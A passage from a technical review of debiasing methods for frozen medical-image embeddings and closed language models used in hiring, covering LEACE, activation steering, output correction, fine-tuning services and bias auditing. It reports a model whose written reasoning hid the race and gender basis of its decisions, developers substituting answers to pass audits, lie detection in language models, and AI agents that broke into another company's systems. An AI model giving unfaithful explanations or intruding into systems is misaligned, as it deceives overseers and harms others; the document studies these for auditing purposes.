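After erasure, the gap for patients under 40 shrank by two thirds with BiomedCLIP and by a quarter with RAD-DINO, while the AUC for diagnosis fell by only about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. The racial gap with BiomedCLIP also halved, but its confidence interval included zero, so that change may be noise. Patients aged 80 and over did worse with BiomedCLIP, as their underdiagnosis rate went from 0.027 below the reference group's to 0.035 above it.

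These results come from only three repetitions of the experiment. Askari and Golnari also fitted the eraser on all the patients, including those in the test set, to study the effect of erasure rather than build a usable tool. A hospital would have to fit it on past patients and apply it to new ones, whose group averages would match less exactly.

Non-linear probes could still recover much of what LEACE had removed. Their AUC for sex on RAD-DINO's embeddings fell only from 0.998 to 0.994. Their AUC for age fell further, from 0.853 to 0.692 on RAD-DINO and from 0.820 to 0.561 on BiomedCLIP. BiomedCLIP lost more of its age information and also had the larger drop in age gaps, as you would expect if the heads had been using age, but two backbones are too few to be sure.

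Askari and Golnari found that erasing demographic information from the embeddings did not protect patients against membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a patient's X-rays were in the head's training data. On RAD-DINO, the attack's AUC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. Switching to a linear head reduced it to 0.694 without making diagnosis less accurate, so the type of head affected this privacy risk far more than the demographic information in the embedding did.

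### Hiding sex in Google's CT embeddings

Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, studied a case much like the hospital's. They used embeddings from CT Foundation, Google's closed model for CT scans, without access to its weights. The scans came from a lung cancer screening trial, with 10,299 patients for training and 2,199 for testing.

Zheng and colleagues trained a small network to compress each embedding from 1,408 numbers to 500 and reconstruct it, while an adversary tried to predict age and sex from the compressed version. Debiasing reduced a linear classifier's AUC for patients' sex from 0.999 to 0.669 and raised the average error in predicting age from 2.7 to 4.2 years. The trial enrolled people aged 55 to 74, so if ages were evenly spread, always guessing the middle age would give an average error of about five years. The study tested only linear predictors,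 and more information about sex may remain, since non-linear probes could still recover information after LEACE.

Accuracy at predicting lung cancer was the same before and after debiasing, at 0.986 for cancer within one year and 0.977 for cancer within two. This is weak evidence that the predictions remained as good, because cancer is rare even in a screening trial. If 1.4% of the scans came from patients who developed cancer within a year, a classifier that labelled everyone healthy would also have a one-year accuracy of 0.986. The AUC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how common cancer is, and Zheng and colleagues report that it rose slightly for both predictions.

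The gap between men's and women's true positive rates for one-year cancer fell from 0.035 to 0.014. If about 1.4% of scans were positive, the test set had around 160 positive scans, and the drop of 0.021 would amount to one or two positive scans in each sex. The gap would also be small if the classifier caught almost no cancers in either sex. So this result doesn't establish that debiasing made the predictions fairer.

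In a more convincing test, the researchers swapped the labels "cancer" and "no cancer" for a growing share of the men in the training data. With the original embeddings, the head learned to treat men differently, and the gap between the sexes approached 1. With the debiased embeddings, the gap never exceeded 0.046, so the head could no longer apply different rules to men and women, at least not on that scale.

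### Why hiding an attribute doesn't equalise errors

Even perfect erasure wouldn't guarantee equal error rates when a disease is more common in one group. The hospital's effusion classifier shows why. In the earlier example, 20% of group A and 10% of group B have an effusion. Suppose that the hospital applies LEACE and trains a linear head, and that ill patients score d points higher on average than healthy ones in both groups. If healthy patients average m_A and m_B, the overall averages are

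group A: m_A + 0.2d

group B: m_B + 0.1d

LEACE makes the two groups' mean scores equal, so m_A = m_B − 0.1d. Because effusion is more common in A, equalizing the means lowers the scores of A's patients relative to B's. Healthy patients in A now score 0.1d lower on average than healthy patients in B, and the same is true of ill patients. If the scores are similarly spread out in both groups, a single threshold will miss more of the ill patients in A.

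The shift is small here because the two rates are close. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a much stronger association in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, and the attribute to hide was the chest tube that doctors insert to treat one. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest. By the same calculation, erasure would lower the scores of X-rays with a tube by 0.77d. An X-ray with both a tube and a pneumothorax would then score only 0.23d higher than one with neither.

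The experiment's results largely matched this prediction. He and his colleagues trained linear heads on RAD-DINO embeddings and measured how well they could distinguish each kind of pneumothorax from X-rays with neither kind. "Within-diagnosis LEACE" is their own variant of LEACE.

| Embeddings | AUC, all X-rays | AUC, untreated pneumothorax | AUC, treated pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.886 | 0.949 |
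| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.808 | 0.614 |
| Within-diagnosis LEACE | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.887 |

Before erasure with LEACE, treated cases were easier to detect than untreated ones, probably because the head used the tube as a clue. Afterward, they were much harder to detect. Accuracy fell far less with a small neural-network head, from 0.918 to 0.897 across all X-rays, because that head could still use non-linear information.

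The variant equalises the groups' average scores separately among patients with a pneumothorax and among those without. The overall averages can then differ by as much as the disease rates do, so the head no longer has to lower anyone's score to make them equal. Fitting it requires both labels for each patient, but new patients don't need either label. The variant resembles equalised odds but equalises only average scores, so the groups' scores could still be spread differently around the threshold and produce different true positive rates.

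Neither version hid the tubes completely. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best attack could identify those who had a tube with an AUC of 0.77 after either version, compared with 0.87 before. He and colleagues also tested another group's method for removing protected attributes from X-ray embeddings, which subtracts the average difference between groups. This method made tubes easier for a neural network to identify among patients with the same diagnosis.

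The variant's advantage over LEACE depends on how strongly the attribute and the diagnosis are linked. Across 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, most of them only weakly linked, the improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For a hospital where disease rates differ between groups by ten percentage points, ordinary LEACE may be good enough.

### When debiasing makes the worst group worse

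Some methods try to identify what to remove without group labels. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on frozen CLIP embeddings. The main test, UrbanCars, involves classifying the cars in pictures as city cars or country cars. The pictures contain two shortcuts, the background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. City cars usually appear with a city background and a city object. In the worst group of pictures, both shortcuts are misleading.

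PRISM and RoboShot prompt a language model for attributes that might mislead the classifier, then use text about those attributes to find directions to remove from the embeddings. FairerCLIP requires the user to name the attribute. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for two ways of classifying the pictures. One trains a linear head on the embeddings, and the other compares each picture with text descriptions of the two classes.

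| Method | Trained head | Comparison with text |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 38.71 | 0.00 |
| PRISM | 3.23 | 1.61 |
| PRISM, told the true shortcuts | 17.74 | 30.65 |
| RoboShot | 8.06 | 0.00 |
| FairerCLIP | 8.06 | 58.06 |
| Mertia and colleagues' linear map | 81.18 | 81.18 |

With a trained head, all three existing methods did worse than no debiasing. If the worst group had 62 pictures, as the percentages suggest, PRISM's head classified 2 of them correctly and the undebiased head 24. When the embeddings were instead compared with text, the undebiased ones scored zero, and FairerCLIP beat even the undebiased trained head. A method can therefore help or harm depending on how the user classifies the debiased embeddings.

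Part of the problem was that the language model had to infer the shortcuts from the class names. Those names might suggest that city cars appear on city streets, but not that someone had added hydrants and cows. Giving PRISM the true shortcuts helped, but it still did worse than the undebiased head. Mertia and colleagues think this is because the two shortcuts overlap in the embedding. The directions that represent them have a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 would mean unrelated and 1 identical. Removing one shortcut leaves part of the other, which the head can then rely on. Removing both may also remove information about the cars.

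Their own method looks for pairs of pictures that have different labels but very similar embeddings. Of the 16 million pairs with different labels, 18.1% share a background, an object or both. Among the 986 most similar pairs, 94.8% do. These pairs reveal where the shortcuts are without anyone naming them. The method learns a matrix that multiplies every embedding, choosing it to minimise

mean over P of max(0, s − a) + mean over Q of max(0, b − s)

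P contains similar pairs with different labels, and Q contains dissimilar pairs with the same label. For each pair, s is the cosine similarity after the multiplication. The first term pushes the pairs in P apart until their similarity falls to a, and the second pulls the pairs in Q together until their similarity rises to b. This works on embeddings and needs no text encoder.

The paper's main table lists the undebiased head's overall accuracy as 81.18%, the same figure as the new method's worst-group accuracy. The new method's figure holds up because it is an average over three runs and fits the reported margins over other methods. The undebiased head's figure is probably a mistake. The supplement gives its overall accuracy as 83.87%, and only that number produces the reported 45.16-point difference between overall and worst-group accuracy. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison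 of worst-group accuracy, which is 81.18% for the new method and 38.71% for the undebiased head.

The method helped less on datasets with a single shortcut, where PRISM also did better. In a test on one face dataset with a demographic shortcut for predicting age, only 0.5% of the training examples went against the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy with a trained head was 78.0% without debiasing, 83.2% with PRISM and 84.0% with the new method. Mertia and colleagues didn't test medical images. Their method also assumes that each shortcut is common in one class and rare in the others, which may not hold for a difference between patient groups.

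Switching to another frozen backbone made almost as much difference as debiasing CLIP. Without debiasing, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 38.71% with CLIP, 62.90% with SigLIP, which was also trained on images and text, and 80.65% with DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. The new method added only 3.22 points on DINOv3. A hospital might gain more by changing provider than by repairing the embeddings it has. Switching could help less in medical imaging, however, because Jin and colleagues found in their FairMedFM benchmark that gaps between groups on a given dataset tended to persist across foundation models.

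### Changing what surrounds the embedding

A hospital can also give each group its own decision threshold without changing the embeddings or the head. This takes little compute and can exactly equalise the true positive rates on the patients used to set the thresholds, but it usually causes more false alarms in some groups. The hospital also has to know each new patient's group and be willing to use it.

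Setting separate thresholds for each group also takes a lot of data, as Jin and colleagues point out in the noise-editing study. CheXpert has 14 labels, so it would need 28 thresholds for men and women, or 84 if each sex were divided into three racial groups. Setting each one reliably takes enough ill patients, and the hospital has only 50 in group B.

Another option is to add noise to the images before sending them, as Jin and colleagues did in the noise-editing study. They learned the noise pattern on images for pleural effusion, using only queries, and suggest reusing it for other diseases. For pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), the gap in true positive rates between the sexes fell from 39.0 to 15.5 points, and accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%.

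For pleural effusion, noise learned from queries more than halved the gap among ill patients, but among healthy patients the gap in correct results fell only from 40.5 to 37.0 points. Noise learned with gradients reduced the gap among healthy patients to 28.5 points. A hospital would need to check both gaps before relying on the edited images.

If the closed embedding lacks information about a group, the hospital can train its own encoder and give the head both sets of features. Any head that worked on the closed embedding alone would still be possible, because the new head could ignore the extra features. This is the only one of these workarounds that can raise the limit on what any head can do, because it alone can supply information from the image that the provider's embedding lacks. The hospital can also train its own encoder with group DRO or an adversary, since it has that encoder's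 weights.

The difficulty is getting enough images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained encoders from scratch and compared them with frozen ImageNet features, using a new head trained on balanced data each time, though they didn't combine two encoders. On CelebA, which has about 200,000 photos in total, worst-group accuracy was 85.0% for the encoder trained from scratch and 73.1% for the frozen features. On Waterbirds, which has about 4,800 training images, it was 53.9% for the encoder trained from scratch and 88.7% for the frozen features. A hospital with a few thousand X-rays would probably gain little from training an encoder from scratch, while one with a few hundred thousand might no longer need the closed model. Starting from an open pretrained model would require less data, but the hospital would then depend on that model's weights being available.

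## Can prompts, output corrections or a provider's fine-tuning service replace internal changes in a language model?

An employer who screens job applicants with a closed language model usually gets only text back, and so can't edit the model's embeddings or retrain its head. The employer can still tell the model to be fair, hide the applicants' names, correct the answers, or pay the provider to fine-tune the model. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compares the simplest of these options, an instruction in the prompt, with an internal change to the model that is meant to reduce bias.

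### The same résumé under different names

Karvonen and Marks took more than 100 real résumés from IT workers. They made several versions of each, changing only the name and pronouns so that the applicant seemed to be Black or white, and male or female. A language model then decided whether to interview each applicant. Since nothing else differed, a consistent difference in interview rates had to come from the names and pronouns.

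Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The first is a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second forbids discrimination for or against disadvantaged groups and warns of legal consequences. The third asks the model to check whether a missing requirement is necessary for the job. The fourth is a long statement on fair hiring, which warns that screening systems can favour one group even with good intentions.

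When the prompts contained no details about the employer, the racial gaps averaged 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. The table shows the racial gaps, in percentage points, with Meta's text. Black applicants got more interviews in every case.

| Model | No company details (average) | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Instruction 3 | Instruction 4 |
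|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |

Women also got more interviews than men in most of these tests, usually by smaller margins. The largest gap reported in the abstract, 12%, is an average over the four instructions, and single instructions produced gaps of almost 15 points. The first instruction worked best for GPT-4o and worst for Claude 4 Sonnet. Some of this variation is probably chance, given the number of résumés, but an employer couldn't have chosen a safe instruction by looking at results for another model.

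The lines in Meta's text about welcoming people from all backgrounds don't seem to explain the direction of the bias. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted those lines, and they also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

Asking the models to reason briefly before deciding removed the racial gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash but left a gap of about 4 points for GPT-4o. When the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants, the gaps were about 7 points for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4o. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that rule, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a gap of about 8 points.

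In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés depended on the applicant's apparent race or gender. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it wouldn't have exposed the bias.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

The internal repair, affine concept editing, is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Like concept erasure on embeddings, it is meant to remove the signal that distinguishes the groups.

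Karvonen and Marks first ran each model on artificial texts about people from different groups and averaged the activations at each layer. Call the averages r₊ for white people and r₋ for Black people. They divided the difference by the standard deviation σ of each entry, adding a tiny constant ε to avoid dividing by zero:

d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε)

Dividing d by its own length gives a direction u of length 1. The inner product ⟨r, u⟩ measures how far along that direction a vector r lies, so the midpoint between the two groups is

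b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩)

When the model reads a résumé, the repair replaces each activation vector v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The researchers subtracted one such term for race and another for gender at every layer and for every token (a word or part of a word).

Suppose the group averages lie at 3 and 1 along the race direction, so b is 2. Activations at 2.8 and 0.9 both move to 2, so later steps can no longer use that position to tell the applicants apart. The simpler option of setting the position to 0 may move activations far from where either group's normally lie. In early tests, it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

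The method lacks LEACE's guarantee. Dividing by σ can make u point in a different direction from the unscaled difference between the averages, and the edit then leaves some of that difference in place. The method therefore has to be justified by how well it works in tests.

The next table gives the results with Meta's text. The racial gap is positive when Black applicants got more interviews than white applicants, and negative when they got fewer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

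| Model | Average racial gap before | Average racial gap after | Largest race or gender gap with one instruction, after | MMLU score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 1.4 | 75.7 → 75.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 5.4 | 73.2 → 69.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 77.3 → 76.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 4.1 | 79.9 → 79.8 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the repair typically brought bias below 1% and always below 2.5%. This holds for the averages over the four instructions, where gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. With the third instruction, Gemma-3 12B's gap in favour of women grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points after the repair. But the repair removed most of the large racial gaps, which none of the instructions did reliably.

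It also changed how many people got interviews. For Mistral, the rate for Black applicants fell from 46% to 33%, while the rate for white applicants stayed at about 33%. For Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose to 67%, from 59% for Black applicants and 48% for white applicants. After the repair, an employer would have to recheck the overall interview rate as well as the gap between the groups.

The repair also worked on a hint of race that wasn't used to build it. In this test, the only hint was whether applicants belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black university or a mostly white one. Before the repair, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B both favoured applicants from the historically Black universities by 7.6 points. Afterwards, Mistral favoured applicants from the mostly white ones by 1.0 points, and Gemma-3 12B did so by 2.1 points.

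To do this, the researchers had to read activations at every layer and overwrite them during each run. They could do so with Gemma and Mistral, which have open weights. They measured the bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but couldn't test the remedy on them. Marks works at Anthropic, but the paper reports no attempt to apply the remedy to Claude.

### Do the findings hold up?

Later studies give clearer support for the direction of the bias than for its size. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of invented applicants for about 6,000 real job adverts. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 points. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no clear gap for race or gender.

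The prompts named the employer but did not describe its culture or demand only the best applicants. They were closer to the simple tests in which Karvonen and Marks also found small gaps. It is still unknown whether GPT-5.4-mini's gaps would stay small if the prompts included a page of company text.

Other results depend on the model or the question. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, a 2026 analysis of occupational bias, found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups in Gemma and Llama models. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but recommended lower pay for the women. An employer who corrects only the hiring decisions could miss the pay gap.

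Activation steering has its own critics. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, looked at BBQ, a widely used test that asks questions about people and includes "unknown" as an option. In some questions the text doesn't settle the answer, so "unknown" is correct. The bias score for those questions is

score = a × (2p − 1)

Here a is the share of questions for which the model names a person, and p is the share of those answers that match the stereotype. A model can therefore improve its score just by naming a person less often. When Li and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B, its score on questions about religion fell slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072. But the model also chose "unknown" more often, so a fell from 0.845 to 0.485. These figures imply that p, the stereotyped share of its remaining answers, rose from about 54% to 57%.

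On questions about age, a one-line prompt lowered the share of stereotyped answers from 51.5% to 46.1%, while steering raised it to 55.2%. Li and colleagues consider the prompt the more genuine improvement, although 46.1% is further from an even split than the original figure. With Llama-3.2-3B, steering reduced the stereotyped preference without making the model answer much less often, so the problem with steering varies by model. This problem is unlikely to explain the hiring results, because those models had to answer yes or no and Karvonen and Marks compared the interview rates directly.

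*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that steering a model by switching off features linked to race greatly reduced racial bias for technical jobs but could increase it for manual ones. Gender bias was easier than racial bias to separate from the model's other behavior.

### What instructions and hidden names can do

Instructions and name removal change only the input, so they work with any interface. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 60 Japanese-format résumés with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a ten-point scale, applicants with female names scored 0.16 points higher than otherwise identical applicants with male names. An instruction to ignore names and gender reduced this gap to 0.14, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

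Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap. This was inevitable in this test because the name was the only clue to gender, so the male and female résumés became identical without it. Real résumés contain other clues. As a side effect, GPT-4o refused 42% of requests when a placeholder for a private person replaced the name.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested the clues that remain in résumés without names. They wrote 100 such résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with particular groups. The models could infer ethnicity and gender almost perfectly and tended to favour the details associated with Chinese and white men. Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity. The added details were deliberately stereotypical, so real résumés would probably reveal less.

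An employer could also delete mentions of languages and hobbies, but languages are sometimes a qualification. Affine concept editing has the advantage of acting on the model's internal signal of race or gender, without anyone having to list every clue.

### Choosing or correcting the answer

A customer can also leave the prompt alone and work on what comes out. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, used a second model as a judge, which rates each proposed word for fairness and fluency from 0 to 1. The combined score is

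score = α × fairness + (1 − α) × fluency

The simplest scheme, best-of-N, collects several candidate words and keeps the one with the highest score. In another, the judge explains what is wrong with a word and the first model revises it. In a third, the model checks its own word against a list of fairness principles. All three can run on text alone, though best-of-N then needs a separate request for each candidate.

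Raheem tested three ways of correcting outputs on 100 English sentences with a missing word. GPT-4o-mini's average fairness rating was 0.52 without correction, 0.57 with best-of-N, 0.76 with self-checking and 0.92 with critique and revision. Best-of-N did not help the three smaller models, because their candidates were nearly all the same word. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 20-word continuations of ten prompts, critique and revision raised the rating from 0.46 to about 0.65.

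These gains partly result from the test's design. GPT-4o-mini rated the fairness of each revision, and the loop continued until the rating reached 0.8 or the attempts ran out. The same model then graded the result, with no human check. In one example, about nurses looking to a surgeon for guidance, it rated the version with "him" 0.30 and the version with "her" 1.00. A judge that scores this way could worsen bias in hiring, where many models already favour women.

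A judge who sees one application at a time also has little evidence of bias, because neither "Yes" nor "No" is biased by itself. Bias shows only when someone compares decisions under different names. Karvonen and Marks had GPT-4o review the reasoning behind biased decisions, and it found no mention of race or gender.

Other corrections use the probabilities of possible next words. Raheem describes FUDGE, an earlier method that trains a small classifier to estimate how likely a text is to meet some requirement if a given word comes next. It then reweights each word's probability:

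p′(w) ∝ p(w) × c(w)

If the model gives "him" a probability of 0.6 and "her" 0.3, and the classifier gives them 0.4 and 0.8, the two words end up equally likely. The method needs the probabilities of many candidate words, which limits its use with closed models.

For a yes-or-no decision, the employer needs much less. It could submit the same résumé under four names, one for each combination of race and gender, and average the probability of "Yes". The result would be the same whichever of those names the applicant had. If probabilities weren't available, the employer could take a vote of the four answers. Either way, screening would cost four times as much, and clues to race or gender elsewhere in the résumé would still affect the result. Karvonen and Marks didn't test this method.

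Researchers have also used repeated queries to correct a model's tendency to pick an option because of its position in a list. *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that correcting probabilities this way takes rapidly more computation as the number of options grows. Five options, for example, can appear in 120 orders.

Their alternative, SteerFair, edits activations. They recorded activations for questions paired with the answer in a fixed position, such as always the first. They found the direction in which those activations varied most, combined the directions for different positions, and subtracted the result from the model's activations when it answered new questions. With LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, the standard deviation of accuracy across answer orders fell from 12.6 to 5.4 points on one dataset, while average accuracy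 stayed at about 71%. For InstructBLIP, it fell from 24.2 to 0.6 points, but accuracy was about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the model may only have been guessing more consistently. SteerFair needs the same internal access as affine concept editing, and Adila and colleagues didn't test it on demographic bias.

### What a fine-tuning service can't train

Provider-run fine-tuning changes the weights, but it gives the customer less control than an internal repair would. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists three training methods. Supervised training makes the answers in the customer's examples more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Reinforcement fine-tuning rewards answers that get a high grade on the customer's task.

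All three objectives depend on the model's weights only through the answers it gives and their probabilities. Supervised training, for example, minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x; θ)

where x is a prompt, y is the desired answer and θ are the weights. Adversarial debiasing needs a further term in the objective, for how well an adversary can read the applicant's gender from the model's activations. The customer would need those activations to train the adversary, and the provider would have to add the term.

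No choice of training data can replace the adversary's loss term. Two versions of a model could give every answer with the same probability even though only one has activations that reveal gender. Supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning would then score both versions equally on any set of examples, but the adversary's loss would differ between them. The same applies to a penalty on how strongly activations depend on gender.

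But an employer may care only about equal decisions. It could fine-tune a model on the same résumés under different names, keeping the correct decision for each résumé the same, or reward the model for reaching that decision. Karvonen and Marks think targeted fine-tuning might eventually help, though they didn't try it. A model trained this way could still fail when the company text or the job changes, as models given instructions did.

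The closest comparison of the three approaches concerns a different bias, a model's unfair preference for its own texts when it acts as a judge. In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), three of four steering vectors corrected 97% of the biased judgments, compared with 49% for DPO and none for a prompt. The same vectors were less reliable at leaving sound judgments unchanged.

*Acmite* (2026) suggests how much an internal training objective can add. Its method cut the gender bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions by 71.1%, but by 4.4% without a term based on mutual information. The gain can't come only from the model answering fewer questions, because the bias score also fell by 50.8% on questions with a clear answer, and accuracy on those rose slightly. The version without the term still used another specialised objective, so the 4.4% figure doesn't show what a provider's standard service would achieve.

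### What providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, which already offered few models. A customer noted in the company forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only GPT-4.1 variants were available for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. An employer who debiases one of these models will lose the debiased version when OpenAI retires the base model, and won't be able to train a replacement on OpenAI's service.

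Other companies still sell fine-tuning services. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine tuning* documentation lists o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as a private preview, and says that training pauses automatically when a job has cost $5,000. The software company Tessl (2026) reported on its blog that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

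OpenAI also still sells embeddings. In a correction to its 2026 *Deprecation notice*, it says it is not retiring text-embedding-3-small. An employer could train its own screening head on those embeddings and apply the methods for frozen features. But the embeddings come from a separate model, so this would replace the chat model in the hiring process without changing the chat model's own bias.

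## What can an auditor establish without seeing inside the model?

Auditing a biased hiring model takes less access than fixing it, because an auditor only has to find and report the bias, while an employer has to change the model's decisions. People disagree about how much less. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that querying a model isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, answered that query access is the minimum every auditor should get, and that it has its own advantages. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test parts of both arguments.

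### What queries can miss

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs, such as the résumés that a hiring model might receive, and has to guess which ones would expose a problem. Queries can therefore prove that a fault exists but can't, without further assumptions, rule one out. Gradients make the search more efficient because the auditor can calculate which change to an input would affect the output most, instead of trying changes one by one. Researchers found some of the best attacks on closed language models by running gradient searches on open models and then trying the results on the closed ones.

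An interface also hides which part of the system produced an answer. If a hiring model gives fair answers, an auditor can't tell whether the model is fair or a filter is blocking its unfair answers. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because the explanation may leave out the real reason, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study.

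Casper and colleagues illustrate what internal access could add with a chatbot that may tell conservative and liberal users what each wants to hear. To show that it doesn't, an auditor limited to queries can only collect examples in which it didn't. An auditor with access to the model's activations could train a probe on them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the probe failed, this would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both groups alike, since it can't react to a difference it doesn't represent.

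Such a probe will rarely fail, because a language model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly retain that information. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

### The case for querying

Cen and Alur compare access to a trained model with access to its training data, training procedure or architecture. The last three can point to likely problems. But the same data, procedure and architecture can produce many different models, some fairer than others, so only the trained model gives direct evidence of how the product will behave.

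One argument for letting auditors at least query a model is that queries expose little of the developer's technology. Auditors can also run queries before release and on invented cases. A regulator can use the same test on any model that takes the same kind of input, whichever vendor made it, and doesn't have to rewrite the test when a vendor changes the model's architecture.

Auditors don't always get even query access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers couldn't query the main model involved.

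Cen and Alur argue that human hiring managers can hide their preferences if they know they are being tested, whereas black-box results from a hiring AI are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice. That holds only if the interface, which the developer controls, returns the deployed model's real answers.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than queries, and they agree with Casper and colleagues that internal access may reveal more about how to correct a fault.

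### How much evidence is enough?

To work out what evidence an audit needs, Cen and Alur treat it as a statistical test. The auditor picks a requirement, such as a maximum gap η between two groups, and defines

g(f) = |rate in group A − rate in group B| − η

The model f complies if g(f) is zero or less. The auditor chooses whether to presume that the model complies or that it doesn't until the evidence proves otherwise.

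Whether an auditor presumes compliance or violation can decide the result. The hospital's effusion classifier caught 80 of 100 ill patients in group A and 30 of 50 in group B, a gap of 0.20 with a standard error of about 0.08. If the limit is 0.10, the measured gap is 1.25 standard errors above it, but a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.64 to conclude that the true gap exceeds the limit. The classifier therefore passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes a violation.

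With so few patients, even a measured gap of zero wouldn't overturn a presumption of non-compliance. If the classifier caught 75% of the ill patients in both groups, the gap would be only 1.33 standard errors below the limit. The hospital would need just over 150 ill patients in group A and 75 in group B for that result to overturn the presumption.

The presumption also affects how much a developer wants to share. A developer presumed compliant benefits from sharing little data, while one that has to prove compliance benefits from sharing more. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, doesn't specify which presumption the auditor should test. Its rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant."

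### Trading access for queries

Goyal and colleagues measured how much internal access helps an auditor compared with other resources. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into a model each one could see, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters it had for analysing the answers. At the lowest level of access, an auditor saw only the model's prediction. Higher levels added the raw score, then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

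In one task, the auditor had to estimate a classifier's demographic parity gap. The researchers trained 1,650 classifiers, each with five inputs and fewer than 900 weights, on synthetic data. A term in the training loss rewarded or penalised the difference between two groups, so the classifiers' gaps varied widely. The auditor saw 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, and the classifier's responses.

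Another task tested the assumption that the interface returns the model's actual response to each query. The auditor has to decide whether each response is for the person they asked about or whether the developer has substituted the response for a similar person, for whom the model gives the opposite answer with about the same confidence. This task used 1,500 synthetic classifiers of the same size.

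The last task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the auditor had to tell lies from honest replies. The table shows the main results. Scores for the second and third tasks are AUCs, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Outputs only | Effect of internal access | Effect of more queries or examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a parity gap | Quite accurate with 100 queries and a large auditor | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with all but the smallest auditors |
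| Spot a swapped response | About 0.50 | Raw score adds 0.08, last hidden layer 0.06, middle layer almost nothing, first layer 0.05 | No help with predictions alone; otherwise helps up to about 100 queries per model |
| Spot a lie | 0.78–0.91, depending on the model | Last hidden layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |

An auditor who estimated the parity gap by counting decisions for 50 people per group could have a standard error as high as 0.10, and reducing it to 0.01 could take 5,000 people per group. Goyal and colleagues' auditors had trained on 1,155 other classifiers with known gaps, an advantage that a real auditor would lack.

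For equal opportunity, queries are the cheap part, because each useful one takes a patient whose effusion a radiologist has confirmed.

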